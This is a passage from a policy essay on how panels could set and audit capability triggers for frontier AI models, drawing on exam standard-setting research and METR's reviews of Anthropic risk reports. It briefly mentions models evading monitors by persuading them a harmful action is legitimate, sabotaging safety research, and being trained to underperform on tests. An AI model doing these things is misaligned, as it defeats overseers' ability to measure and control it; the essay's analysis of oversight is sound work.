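Like non-experts in licensing, people who represent those at risk, such as public health officials and patients' groups, should mainly take part earlier, when the authority decides how much help is too much. One of them could attend each panel without rating, to challenge assumptions about who would be harmed.

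Filling 20 seats would be difficult. In the ransomware study, about one in five of the people approached took part, and at that rate the organisers would need to invite about 96. The same specialists also tend to appear in more than one study. Of the nine people named as participants in the Cybench study, one was a co-author of that study and three others were co-authors of the ransomware study. This is understandable in a young field, but two panels drawn from the same small group may make the same mistakes.

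The developer whose model the trigger will govern should not recruit the panelists, run the meeting or pay the panelists directly. A public body could do this and charge developers a fee. Anyone who works for a developer or owns shares in one should not be a panelist. Evaluation specialists who have done paid testing for a developer could serve if they declare that work and the organisers also calculate the trigger without their ratings.

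Pay affects who can afford to take part, and unpaid panels would favour people whose employers want them there. The Cybench study offered $200 for its two-hour meeting. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate that a full set of judgements for one scenario takes up to a month of part-time work. If that meant 60 hours at the same rate, each panelist would receive $6,000 and the two panels would cost $120,000.

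Some test questions could help an attacker, so panelists may need a security clearance to see them. That would shrink the pool further and favour people who have worked for governments. A few cleared members of each panel could instead study the questions and describe to the others what skills the questions require. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), has a similar arrangement for published results, in which an independent third party receives the sensitive details. The uncleared panelists would be rating a test they had not fully seen, so the organisers should check whether their estimates differ from those of the cleared members.

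### Training the panel and asking the question

Panelists should begin by using a current model for several hours, in a secure setting and without its usual safeguards if possible. They should also watch novices use it, because a biologist who knows what to ask may get excellent answers and wrongly assume that a beginner would too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who had the models' help.

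Panelists should then answer some of the test questions before they see the answer key, as licensing panelists do. They also need to know how the test combines its parts. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that turns results on several biology tests into a single score. Two models with very different strengths can get the same score on such an index. If one of them gives no help at a step where most novices fail, it may be much less dangerous than the other.

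The written threat scenario replaces the description of the borderline examinee and has to be much more detailed. In the Cybench study, experts had to ask how well the company defended itself, how good the criminals were at using AI, and how much time the criminals had. They also asked whether the model could solve a puzzle once or every time. In their later method, Murray and colleagues define the hardest task a model can solve as one that it solves more than nine times out of ten, while usually failing at anything harder.

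The scenario must also specify the safeguards in place. In the epidemic survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. Two panelists who agreed about what AI could do might therefore give estimates that differ threefold because they assumed different safeguards.

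Panelists then make practice estimates of results the organisers already know. In the laboratory trial, for example, 55 percent of the internet group and 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells. Panelists who guess 90 percent for both groups learn that they overestimate novices before their ratings count. Many experts will have read the published results, so the organisers would do better to use unpublished trials.

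The organisers can also plant errors. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. Doctors on licensing panels were much less critical of altered data, but one expert is too few to show that AI panels would do better.

Panelists could give their ratings by estimating how many out of 100 people like those in the scenario would complete the work with a model that scores 40, 60 or 80 on the test. The organisers should vary the order of these levels. Some experts in the Cybench study felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles always became harder.

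Suppose that seven people in 100 would succeed without AI, and that the authority wants safeguards once a model adds ten more, for a total of 17. Three panelists might give these invented estimates:

| Panelist | Score of 40 | Score of 60 | Score of 80 | Score at which 17 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 13 | 25 | 66.7 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 14 | None up to 80 |
| C | 10 | 19 | 40 | 55.6 |

The last column assumes that successes rise in a straight line between two scores. Panelist A's estimates rise from 13 at a score of 60 to 25 at a score of 80, so they reach 17 a third of the way along, at 66.7. The organisers cannot average the three results because B's estimates have no crossing point at 17, but they can take the median, 66.7. Unlike a licensing board, they should round down, to 66, so that the developer acts before a model reaches the level of concern.

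An Angoff panelist always produces a cut score, but B's answer is legitimate without one. B may think no score on a written test would show that a model can help with physical work. If half the panel agreed with B, the organisers should report that this test cannot support a trigger.

### Other ways to set the trigger

An alternative is to start from a limit on risk and work backwards to the trigger. In Parry and colleagues' forecasts, for example, the median forecaster put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded at the core tasks, and at 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. A government with a yearly limit of 1 percent could place the trigger halfway between those two success rates, at about 38 percent.

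This makes the link between the trigger and the harm explicit, and it lets a government compare AI with other dangers. But the risk estimates still come from a panel, whose members disagree widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates of the risk of such an outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. A forecaster at the top of that range would consider the limit already reached. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that risk thresholds measure risk directly but are difficult to implement reliably.

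Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds. They think a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and leave experts little to dispute once the results are in. It is better to argue while designing the evaluation than when a model is waiting for release. Developers could, for instance, set the threshold at any ability beyond what attackers already have. They would then not need to estimate the probability of an epidemic, but a model can exceed attackers' existing abilities by too little to matter in practice.

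A more direct approach is to run trials that measure how much a model helps people. Anthropic ran two on its Claude Mythos Preview model, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Trials replace much of the panel's guesswork with observed results, which is a strong argument for them given how far off the predictions were in 2025.

However, the results depend heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems they could solve at a computer. A rule to act when AI doubles novices' success would have been triggered in that study but not in the laboratory trial, although both used models from 2025. The control group's success rate also limits how large the ratio can be. If a quarter of the control group succeeds, no model can raise the success rate more than fourfold.

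Laboratory trials also need many people when success is rare. If 6.6 percent succeed without AI, researchers using the conventional statistical test would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each group. Their trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. A test score is available within days of a model's completion, so developers will probably want to base a trigger on a test even if trials give better evidence.

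AI models could also stand in for the panelists. In the ransomware study, simulated experts built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave probabilities within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and they sometimes predicted less help from a more capable model. Using them would also give one developer's product a role in setting limits on developers. Simulated experts seem more useful for finding unclear questions before the human panel meets.

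A panel is still needed for the parts of an attack that no trial can ethically include, such as releasing a pathogen. For the laboratory work, panels and trials can support each other. In the 2025 trial, about five novices in 100 completed the core tasks with that summer's models, and researchers can give those models the panel's test. If a panelist's estimates imply that 27 in 100 would have succeeded, the facilitator can point out the conflict during training. Each new trial would add another measured success rate, leaving the panel to estimate only the rates between and beyond those measured.

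## What an outsider would need to audit an AI trigger decision

STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, contains an example that an auditor could practise on. McCaslin and colleagues invented it in 2025 to show developers what good reporting looks like. In it, a fictional panel of eight biosecurity experts goes through three rounds of a Delphi exercise, in which people typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts treat scores of 45 to 65 percent on a test as moderately concerning and higher scores as highly concerning.

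The bands work like two cut scores, at 45 and 65. The table marks the specimen against Pitoniak's five criteria for procedure.

| Criterion | What the specimen discloses | What an auditor would still ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | The number of rounds and the two bands | The plan and its date, the rule for combining answers, and what the developer must do in each band |
| Practicability | An exercise small enough for other developers to repeat | Whether the experts found it possible to judge danger from a test score |
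| Implementation | The number of experts and their field | How the organisers chose them, who employs them, what attack they had in mind, and whether they had seen any model's results |
| Feedback | — | Each expert's confidence in each boundary, and any objections |
| Documentation | The final bands | Every answer in every round, and the summaries the experts saw in between |

A developer that follows the rest of STREAM would answer some of these questions elsewhere in its report. Under the standard's 28 criteria, it would state, among other things, whether it chose its score ranges before or after running the test and whether people disagreed notably about what the results meant. But experts who disagreed about where to set the ranges can still agree about a model's results. STREAM's criteria also cover only the reporting, so, as with the professional *Standards*, a candid account of eight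 unsuitable experts could still get full marks.

The bands alone do not require anyone to act. A developer could call a model moderately concerning and still release it without breaking any commitment. An auditor would also need to know which score counts, because a model's score varies from run to run. If a model averages 63 percent over ten runs and reaches 67 percent in the best one, it falls in the lower band by its average and the higher band by its maximum.

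The experts' individual answers matter because very different panels can produce the same boundary. Suppose the lower boundary is the average of the eight final answers. These two invented panels would both set it at 45:

| | Final answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 44, 45, 45, 45, 45, 45, 45, 46 | 0.2 |
| Panel B | 30, 30, 35, 40, 50, 55, 60, 60 | 4.5 |

Another eight experts like those on panel B could easily have chosen a cut score of 40 or 50. Panel B also seems to be split into two groups, averaging about 34 and 56, much like the two groups in the Cybench study. Panel A looks more dependable, but the auditor would want to see its first-round answers to check for conformity.

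### The file behind the trigger

An auditor needs what an ordinary standard-setting record contains, adapted to a product that changes every few months. The most important items are these:

1. A dated plan, which the organisers lodge with an outside party before anyone tests the model. It states the trigger, the score that counts and the action that follows.
2. The exact versions of the model and the test, with the tools, prompts and safeguards in use.
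3. Every panelist's ratings in every round, under code numbers.
4. Dissent, both from panelists and from staff who disagreed about whether the model had reached the trigger.
5. A log of changes to the trigger, with the reason for each and the results the developer had already seen.
6. The name of the person or board that adopted the trigger, and of whoever decided whether the model had reached it.

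The date the trigger was set matters most when a score lands near it. If a new model scores 62 and the developer then announces a trigger of 65, an outsider can't tell whether the developer based that number on the panel's judgment or on the model's score. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a developer registers in advance that it will treat a score below 60 percent as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because science undergraduates score 60 percent.

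Test versions can matter as much as model versions. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on its o3 model used ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, with open-ended questions instead of the original multiple-choice ones to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but if a panel had set a trigger of 65 percent on the multiple-choice version, a model that reached it might score well below 65 percent on the open-ended one, so the developer would need to ask the panel again.

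An auditor with the raw answers can catch mistakes that don't show in a summary. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one in its summary. METR also criticised the size of the sample. One miscounted answer could easily move a boundary set by a panel of eight.

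The file needs a log of changes because developers revise their triggers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A revision can be an improvement, for instance when researchers find that a test no longer tracks the danger, but outsiders need the old wording and the reasons for the change to judge whether it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 developers and found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. It also found it unclear who makes the final decision, so the file needs to name that person.

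### Evidence that is too dangerous to publish

Parts of the file could help an attacker, especially the test questions and the detailed threat scenario. The organisers can put these in a sealed annex. The public file would keep a numbered entry for each sealed item, with its date, its length and the reason for sealing it. The organisers would also publish a hash of the annex, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor could recompute the hash years later to check whether the annex has changed.

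Reviewers with security clearances would then read the annex and publish signed answers to questions fixed in advance. The questions could include whether recalculating from the ratings gives the same trigger, whether the test questions fit the scenario, and whether any sealed item would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. At least two reviewers should answer separately, so that readers learn of any disagreement.

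An outside audit takes time. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes how SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment, though Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. A developer with a finished model will not want to wait two months, so reviewers should examine the panel's work and the trigger before the model exists.

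Reviewers can judge redactions best when they see both versions of a document. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could tell readers whether the missing passages mattered. METR opens its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions.

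Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information. Some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Commercial secrecy can remove more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

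Even with a good table, readers must rely on METR's judgment. Cotra (2026), who worked on one of METR's investigations, objects to that reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. She wants evaluators to share as much of the underlying evidence as possible, though she accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

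For a trigger, the organisers can meet much of this objection by sealing individual items instead of whole documents. The eight coded lists of scores, the dates, the formula and the name of the person who adopted the result contain no information about how to grow a virus. If the organisers published these, anyone could recompute the trigger and would have to trust the cleared reviewers only about the questions and the scenario.

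### Dividing the roles

A developer often writes its own trigger, tests its own model and decides whether the model has reached the trigger. Carelessness or self-interest in any of these jobs can defeat the others. For example, a developer with a strict trigger of 45 could stay below it by giving the model weaker tools during the test. The jobs could go to different people:

| Job | Who could do it | What the developer would contribute |
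|---|---|---|
| Decide how much help is too much | A legislature or regulator | Evidence about what models can do |
| Turn that standard into a score | An independent panel that a public body recruits and pays | Access to current models during the panel's training |
| Test the model | An outside evaluator | Engineers who know how to get the best performance from it |
| Decide whether the model has reached the trigger | A named official with no stake in the model's release | A written response, including any objections |
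| Audit the file | Someone who did none of the other jobs | The complete file |

Testing is the hardest job to hand over to an outsider. The developer's engineers know the model best, and an outside evaluator who gets weaker performance from it will report too low a score. One solution is for both to run the test and to use the higher score, with an explanation of any large gap.

Anthropic has provided some of what an outsider would need. In October 2026 it announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees. According to 春夏冬, the team has six members, who can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it makes the final decision about what falls into those categories. METR keeps the right to say how much access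 it actually had.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which must accept its examiners, Anthropic admits METR voluntarily. The arrangement gives an outsider a much better view of the three jobs, but Anthropic still does all three and makes the decisions that METR's team would examine.

Payment is another weak point. Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. In the long run, it would like a pooled fund or a government to pay evaluators. Neither funding source exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work.

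The shortage of specialists affects these jobs too. Two of STREAM's eight authors worked at METR and two at SecureBio, and both organizations review Anthropic's reports. If METR helped write a trigger, a different organization should audit it.

### What the state laws reach

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

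SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the developer is free to choose the approach. The statute does not require a panel, a plan dated before the results, or a record of who disagreed. A developer could probably comply by writing that it sets thresholds after consulting experts and reviewing test results.

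Two other provisions of the California law would help an auditor. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which supplies part of the log of changes. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the redaction and give its reasons as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The sealed annex would therefore have some legal basis, though the law does not require the developer to create the panel's ratings.

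New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. How much these audits reveal about a trigger will depend on what auditors check the developer's conduct against. If they use the developer's own framework, they can test only the commitments in it. An auditor could truthfully certify that a developer "consulted experts" without learning that half the experts wanted a trigger of 34 and the other half wanted 56.

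AI developers' current frameworks would give an outside auditor little basis for checking a trigger decision. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median total was 18 percent. No developer scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Yet a developer that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers are partly choosing to be vague.

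An auditor may also have to establish which document the audit covers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its voluntary safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If the audit required by law covers only the compliance framework, it could miss a trigger that appears only in the voluntary policy.

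### What METR could and could not settle

METR's review of October 20, 2026 shows what an outsider can do with a fairly good record. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 15, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR's team received its new access, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted any of the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

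The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Because their conclusion relies on limited capability, it may not hold for a more capable model, and measuring capability well becomes more important. The reviewers found a fault in that measurement. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade internal monitoring. According to 春夏冬, the reviewers thought that the benchmark missed some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and that later incidents had shown models using them.

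The reviewers also read the private version of the report, which included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded that were left out of the public version. After reading these examples, they thought that the monitoring was weaker, and two ways for a model to sabotage safety research were riskier, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. A member of the public could not have found this problem from the redacted report alone.

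The reviewers could not establish that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. They agreed with Anthropic's answer as a best guess about the models, but did not endorse how Anthropic had reached it. METR had made a similar distinction in its review of the February report. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research based only on the evidence in that report, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

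In November, METR had much greater access and took up a question closer to a trigger decision. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". According to the companion assessment of Anthropic's research, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain.

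Even with more access, an auditor could not give a definite yes or no on a trigger that depends on the word "plausible". If the trigger were 66 percent on a named version of a test, an auditor with the file could tell within a day whether a model that scored 67 had reached it. The dispute would then be about whether 66 was the right number, and both sides could use the panel's ratings and reasons.

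## What a sound procedure cannot establish

Both sides in such a dispute could accept that the panel did its work well and still disagree about the cut score of 66, because a second panel run with the same care might have chosen another number. Organisers rarely pay for a second panel, so they rarely find out whether it would. Pitoniak had two panels of accountants use the same method on the same day, and they set different cut scores.

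### Two panels, one method

The sixteen accountants spent the first 45 minutes together, hearing why the examination needs a cut score, taking a ten-question practice test and discussing what a minimally competent CPA knows. They then split into the two matched panels and trained separately in the methods. One panel used Direct Consensus in the morning, and the other used it in the afternoon, after one member had left.

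| | Morning panel | Afternoon panel |
|---|---|---|
| Panelists | 8 | 7 |
| Cut score | 34 of 46 (74%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| Estimated pass rate | 27% | 35% |
| Thought the method would "definitely" or "probably" put the cut score in the right place | 7 | 6 |
| Had very high confidence in the cut score | 3 | 4 |

With roughly 40,000 candidates, the gap of eight percentage points would change the result for about 3,200 people. Almost everyone on both panels thought the method would put the cut score in the right place.

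The panels worked with different versions of the test, and the afternoon version was shorter and slightly harder. Pitoniak's figures allow a rough correction. Candidates would average about 27.9 on the morning version, with a standard deviation of 9.9, so a score of 34 is 0.62 standard deviations above average. On the afternoon version, with an average of 26.2 and a standard deviation of 9.7, the equivalent score is about 32. The difference between the versions explains nearly half of the four-question gap, leaving about two questions.

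The most likely cause of the rest of the difference between the panels is the morning panelists' belief that the pass mark had to be about 75 percent, which the facilitators corrected much sooner in the afternoon session than in the morning one. But the afternoon panel had also spent the morning practising another method on similar questions, and its members may have been tired. One session of each kind is not enough to separate these causes. The eligibility lapses are a less likely explanation, because each panel included one of the two members who had not recently supervised new CPAs.

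The Item Cluster method produced much closer agreement. Its two panels set cut scores that would pass between 48 and 52 percent of candidates, depending on the formula, but the examination's pass rate had recently been between 24 and 28 percent. The morning Direct Consensus panel switched to Item Cluster after lunch, so the same eight accountants recommended one cut score that would pass 27 percent of candidates and another that would pass about 49 percent.

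The panelists' opinions do not show which result to trust. All 15 who answered thought that Direct Consensus would produce a defensible cut score, while only eight thought that Item Cluster, the more consistent method, would. Pitoniak judged that the panels were large enough, that most panelists were suitable and that the evidence ruled out neither method. That is a fair assessment of the procedure, but a licensing board would still have to choose between passing a quarter of the candidates and passing half.

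### From a good procedure to a justified cut score

Suppose the organisers did everything well and the panel recommended 34. To conclude that candidates with 33 should fail, a board has to accept five claims:

1. The method suited the test, the panelists understood it, and everyone followed the plan.
2. The panelists share no serious mistake about what borderline examinees can do.
3. The test measures the ability that the performance standard describes.
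4. The performance standard suits the decision, and the cut score strikes the right balance between wrong passes and wrong failures.
5. Using the cut score has the effects that the board wants.

Procedural evidence is mainly about claim 1. It can give the other claims some support, for instance by showing that the organisers chose varied panelists or that the board discussed both kinds of error, but it cannot show that those claims are true.

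This is one way to understand Pitoniak's point, taken from Kane, that evidence is most useful for ruling out a cut score, because nobody can establish one beyond challenge. Kane wrote in 1994 that "there is no gold standard. There is not even a silver standard".

If, for example, each of the five claims had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. A flawless procedure that made claim 1 certain would raise the chance to 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. Proof that the panelists had misunderstood their task would reduce the chance to zero.

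Zero here means that the argument fails, not that the cut score is unreasonable. The morning accountants' cut score of 34 would pass 27 percent of candidates, which is within the examination's usual range, while the better-informed afternoon panel's 30 would pass more than usual. A flawed process can produce an acceptable cut score by luck or because panelists are repeating an old standard, but the board would need some other reason to adopt it.

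### Mistakes that all the panelists share

A second panel can expose a mistake specific to one meeting, such as the belief about 75 percent, but not one shared by the whole profession.

It can be hard to tell whether a panel has made a mistake. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) describes an early attempt to attach standards to NAEP's results in citizenship and social studies. Nine judges, chosen to be representative by sex, ethnicity and age, said for each exercise what percentage of pupils would realistically have to succeed for them to be satisfied. They made more than 5,000 judgements in three days. For about half of the exercises, the panel wanted more than 80 percent of pupils to succeed, and it generally expected more than pupils actually achieved.

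Glass asked whether this gap was due to a fault in the schools or only to the judges' high hopes. A third possibility is that the judges were wrong about how hard the exercises were. A record of who sat on the panel and how they voted could not distinguish between these explanations. The judges' written reasons might help, and so might a study of what well-taught pupils can do.

Experts on AI misuse could share a mistake in the same way. In forecasts of the 2025 laboratory trial, virologists and superforecasters both expected more novices to succeed than did, with or without AI. Two panels drawn from these groups could have agreed closely on a trigger and both set it too low. A panel may also set the trigger too high, so that a model becomes dangerous before reaching it, if every panelist imagines a lone beginner but the real danger is a small team with some training. Both mistakes are harder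 to notice because nobody can correct a panelist by pointing to a borderline case, a model that was only just dangerous enough.

### A test that measures the wrong thing

Kampa and colleagues' German science test shows how a cut score can fail for reasons no panel could fix. The education ministry wanted to know whether school leavers were ready to study science at university, but the test covered scientific knowledge and reasoning for everyday life.

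After the first round, the nine experts rated their understanding of the task at an average of 4.00 on a four-point scale, the highest possible rating. But they averaged only 1.22 when asked whether they would sign a statement recommending the use of the cut scores. If all nine answered, the published average and spread imply that seven strongly disagreed and two chose the next lowest answer. Kampa and colleagues suspect that two days were too short for the experts to adjust their expectations to what the students could do. The survey exposed these doubts, but it could not show whether the test suited the ministry's purpose.

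The researchers compared students' levels with what they chose to study. Among the 317 students who reported their courses after leaving school, the levels explained only about 3 percent of the variation in whether they had chosen science. Choosing a subject is an imperfect sign of being ready for it, since a well-prepared student may prefer law. But the students' full test scores predicted their choices no better than the levels did, so moving the cut scores could not have made the levels much better at predicting who would study science.

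An AI trigger runs the same risk if it relies on a written test as a proxy for physical work. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test, but the models in that year's laboratory trial did not measurably help novices complete the core tasks. A test can also miss a danger altogether, and METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's benchmark of covert abilities did so. Even if a panel set a sensible cut score on that benchmark, a model that got past its monitors by persuasion could score below it.

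Panelists can object that a test looks unsuitable, as the imaginary panelist B did by refusing to name a trigger score. To check whether the objection is right, organisers have to compare test scores with the ability the test is meant to measure, for instance by watching people work with several models whose scores differ.

### Which mistakes are worse

In *Establishing Performance Standards and Setting Cut-Scores*, Rogers and Ricker (2006) draw the test scores of competent and incompetent people as two overlapping curves. They put the cut score where the rates of wrong passes and wrong failures are equal, and note that this placement is right only if both mistakes are equally serious.

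An invented example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose incompetent candidates average 50, competent ones average 70, both groups are the same size, and scores in each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. (Real competence comes in degrees, so two separate groups are a simplification.) At a score of *c*, the competent curve is *e*^((*c* − 60)/5) times as high as the incompetent one. If a wrong pass does *k* times as much harm as a wrong failure, the cut score that minimises total harm is the point where this ratio equals *k*:

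*c* = 60 + 5 ln *k*

| Harm of a wrong pass, compared with a wrong failure | Best cut score | Competent people who fail | Incompetent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60 | 16% | 16% |
| Twice as bad | 63.5 | 26% | 9% |
| 10 times as bad | 71.5 | 56% | 2% |
| 100 times as bad | 83 | 90% | 0.05% |

Each cut score in the table is right for someone, and the test, the candidates and the method are the same for all of them. The quality of the procedure therefore cannot help anyone choose between 60 and 83.

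Pitoniak's accountants had to make this choice with little guidance. Their orientation followed a manual that described a good standard as high enough to keep out incompetent candidates and "not so high that many competent practitioners are barred". That description covers both mistakes but doesn't indicate how many competent people the profession should turn away to keep out one incompetent person, so each panelist had to decide, perhaps without realising it.

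With an AI trigger, the high scorers are the dangerous ones, so greater concern about missing one lowers the trigger instead of raising it. Suppose harmless models average 50 on a test and dangerous ones average 70, with the same spread. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as restricting a harmless one would set the trigger at 37, which about 90 percent of harmless models would reach. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would set it at 60. A developer that loses sales when it restricts a model has a reason to prefer 60.

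The record can show who chose the weight, whether they had the authority to choose it, and whether they did so before seeing any results. A reader may find no fault with any of this and still think the weight is wrong.

### Whether the consequences come out as intended

People adopt cut scores to achieve goals such as safer medicine or better schools. Glass quotes a report that the school board in Stamford, Connecticut, voted 6 to 2 to require applicants for teaching jobs to show mastery of written and spoken English. Teachers already employed there would also take a test, but those who did poorly would receive lessons. If the board used one cut score for both groups, an applicant who was wrongly failed would not be hired, while an employed teacher who was wrongly failed would have to spend some time in lessons.

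Whether Stamford's pupils gained would depend on things that a panel of English experts could not judge. The lessons might not work, and good mathematics teachers with weak grammar might apply to the next town. Shepard describes a common belief that a test will make people study harder, so that quality rises even if hardly anyone fails. She finds this compelling but thinks it may not be true in a particular case. Researchers can check it by comparing results before and after the test begins.

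For AI, the intended consequence is usually that safeguards reduce the risk. A developer might correctly find that its model has reached the trigger but add filters that a determined attacker can get around in an afternoon. Attackers might also turn to another company's model that has no trigger. The rule might also affect what developers do before their models reach the trigger. A trigger at 66 could encourage a company to prepare safeguards early, a benefit similar to pupils studying harder. It could also encourage the company to train a model to do badly on that test while leaving its dangerous abilities intact.

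### The charge that cut scores are arbitrary

Glass thought problems like these were serious enough to question the whole practice. After reading specialists who claimed they could determine the level of mastery by statistical or psychological means, he concluded that they could do so only arbitrarily. Because the consequences varied so much, he wanted specialists either to make cut scores less arbitrary or to abandon them for safer uses of test results.

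Glass describes experts who picked a percentage without looking at the questions. One always required two-thirds because he was a "liberal guy", while another insisted on 90 percent out of respect for excellence. Glass used two questions from a reading test to show why this cannot work. Both were meant to check whether second-grade pupils recognise the spelling "ir", but 88 percent chose the correct answer when the word was "girl" and only 56 percent when it was "firm". Requiring eight correct answers out of ten would therefore be lenient if the questions were like the "girl" one and severe if they were like the "firm" one.

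The Angoff method avoids this problem because panelists consider each question separately, though the accountants who wanted 75 percent whatever the questions were brought it back. But Glass also examined methods that rely on careful judgement and, according to Shepard, found logical flaws in them and contradictions between their results. Cizek quotes Glass as writing in 1978 that attempts to set standards were "either blatantly arbitrary" or followed from arbitrary premises.

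The best-known reply that year came from James Popham, whom Glass had named as a main source of the idea that tests of this kind need a cut score. Shepard explains that the dispute depended on two meanings of "arbitrary", which can describe a decision that rests on judgement or one made thoughtlessly. Popham accepted that cut scores are arbitrary in the first sense, but argued that educators could still set reasonable and defensible ones. Rogers and Ricker add that measurement specialists also rely on judgement when they write questions, mark essays and interpret scores.

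Popham answers the charge of caprice well, because a panel that trains, studies the questions, explains its ratings and revises them is not acting on a whim. But as Shepard points out, showing that people can set standards carefully does not refute Glass. Two careful panels can still reach different numbers with nothing to show which is better, and a candidate whose score falls between them has a reasonable complaint. The comparison with essay marking does not remove this complaint, since a second marker can reread an essay, while a cut score applies to thousands of people at once.

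Popham, Hambleton and the philosopher Michael Scriven also argued that flawed standards are better than none. Shepard accepts this only if people will make pass-or-fail decisions anyway and the benefits of the standard outweigh the harm from wrong classifications. A licensing board meets the first condition because it has to accept or reject each applicant. Someone evaluating a school's teaching does not, since they can report the whole range of pupils' scores without dividing pupils into two groups. Glass's advice to do without cut scores is much more practical for such an evaluation, and large-scale assessment was the problem he originally set out to study.

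AI developers meet the first condition too, because they have to decide whether to release each model. Without a trigger they would still decide, but probably with less explanation and under more commercial pressure. Glass's objection is still a reason to avoid a single all-or-nothing trigger. If safeguards increase in several steps, a model that scores one point too low misses one step of protection instead of all of it.

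### Fair steps and fair results

Cizek and colleagues explain in a note that due process, the legal idea behind Cizek's definition of standard setting, has two parts. Procedural due process governs the steps a government takes when it acts against someone's life, liberty or property. Officials must follow a systematic, open process that they state in advance and apply uniformly. Substantive due process, which Cizek's definition does not cover, requires the decision itself to be fundamentally fair.

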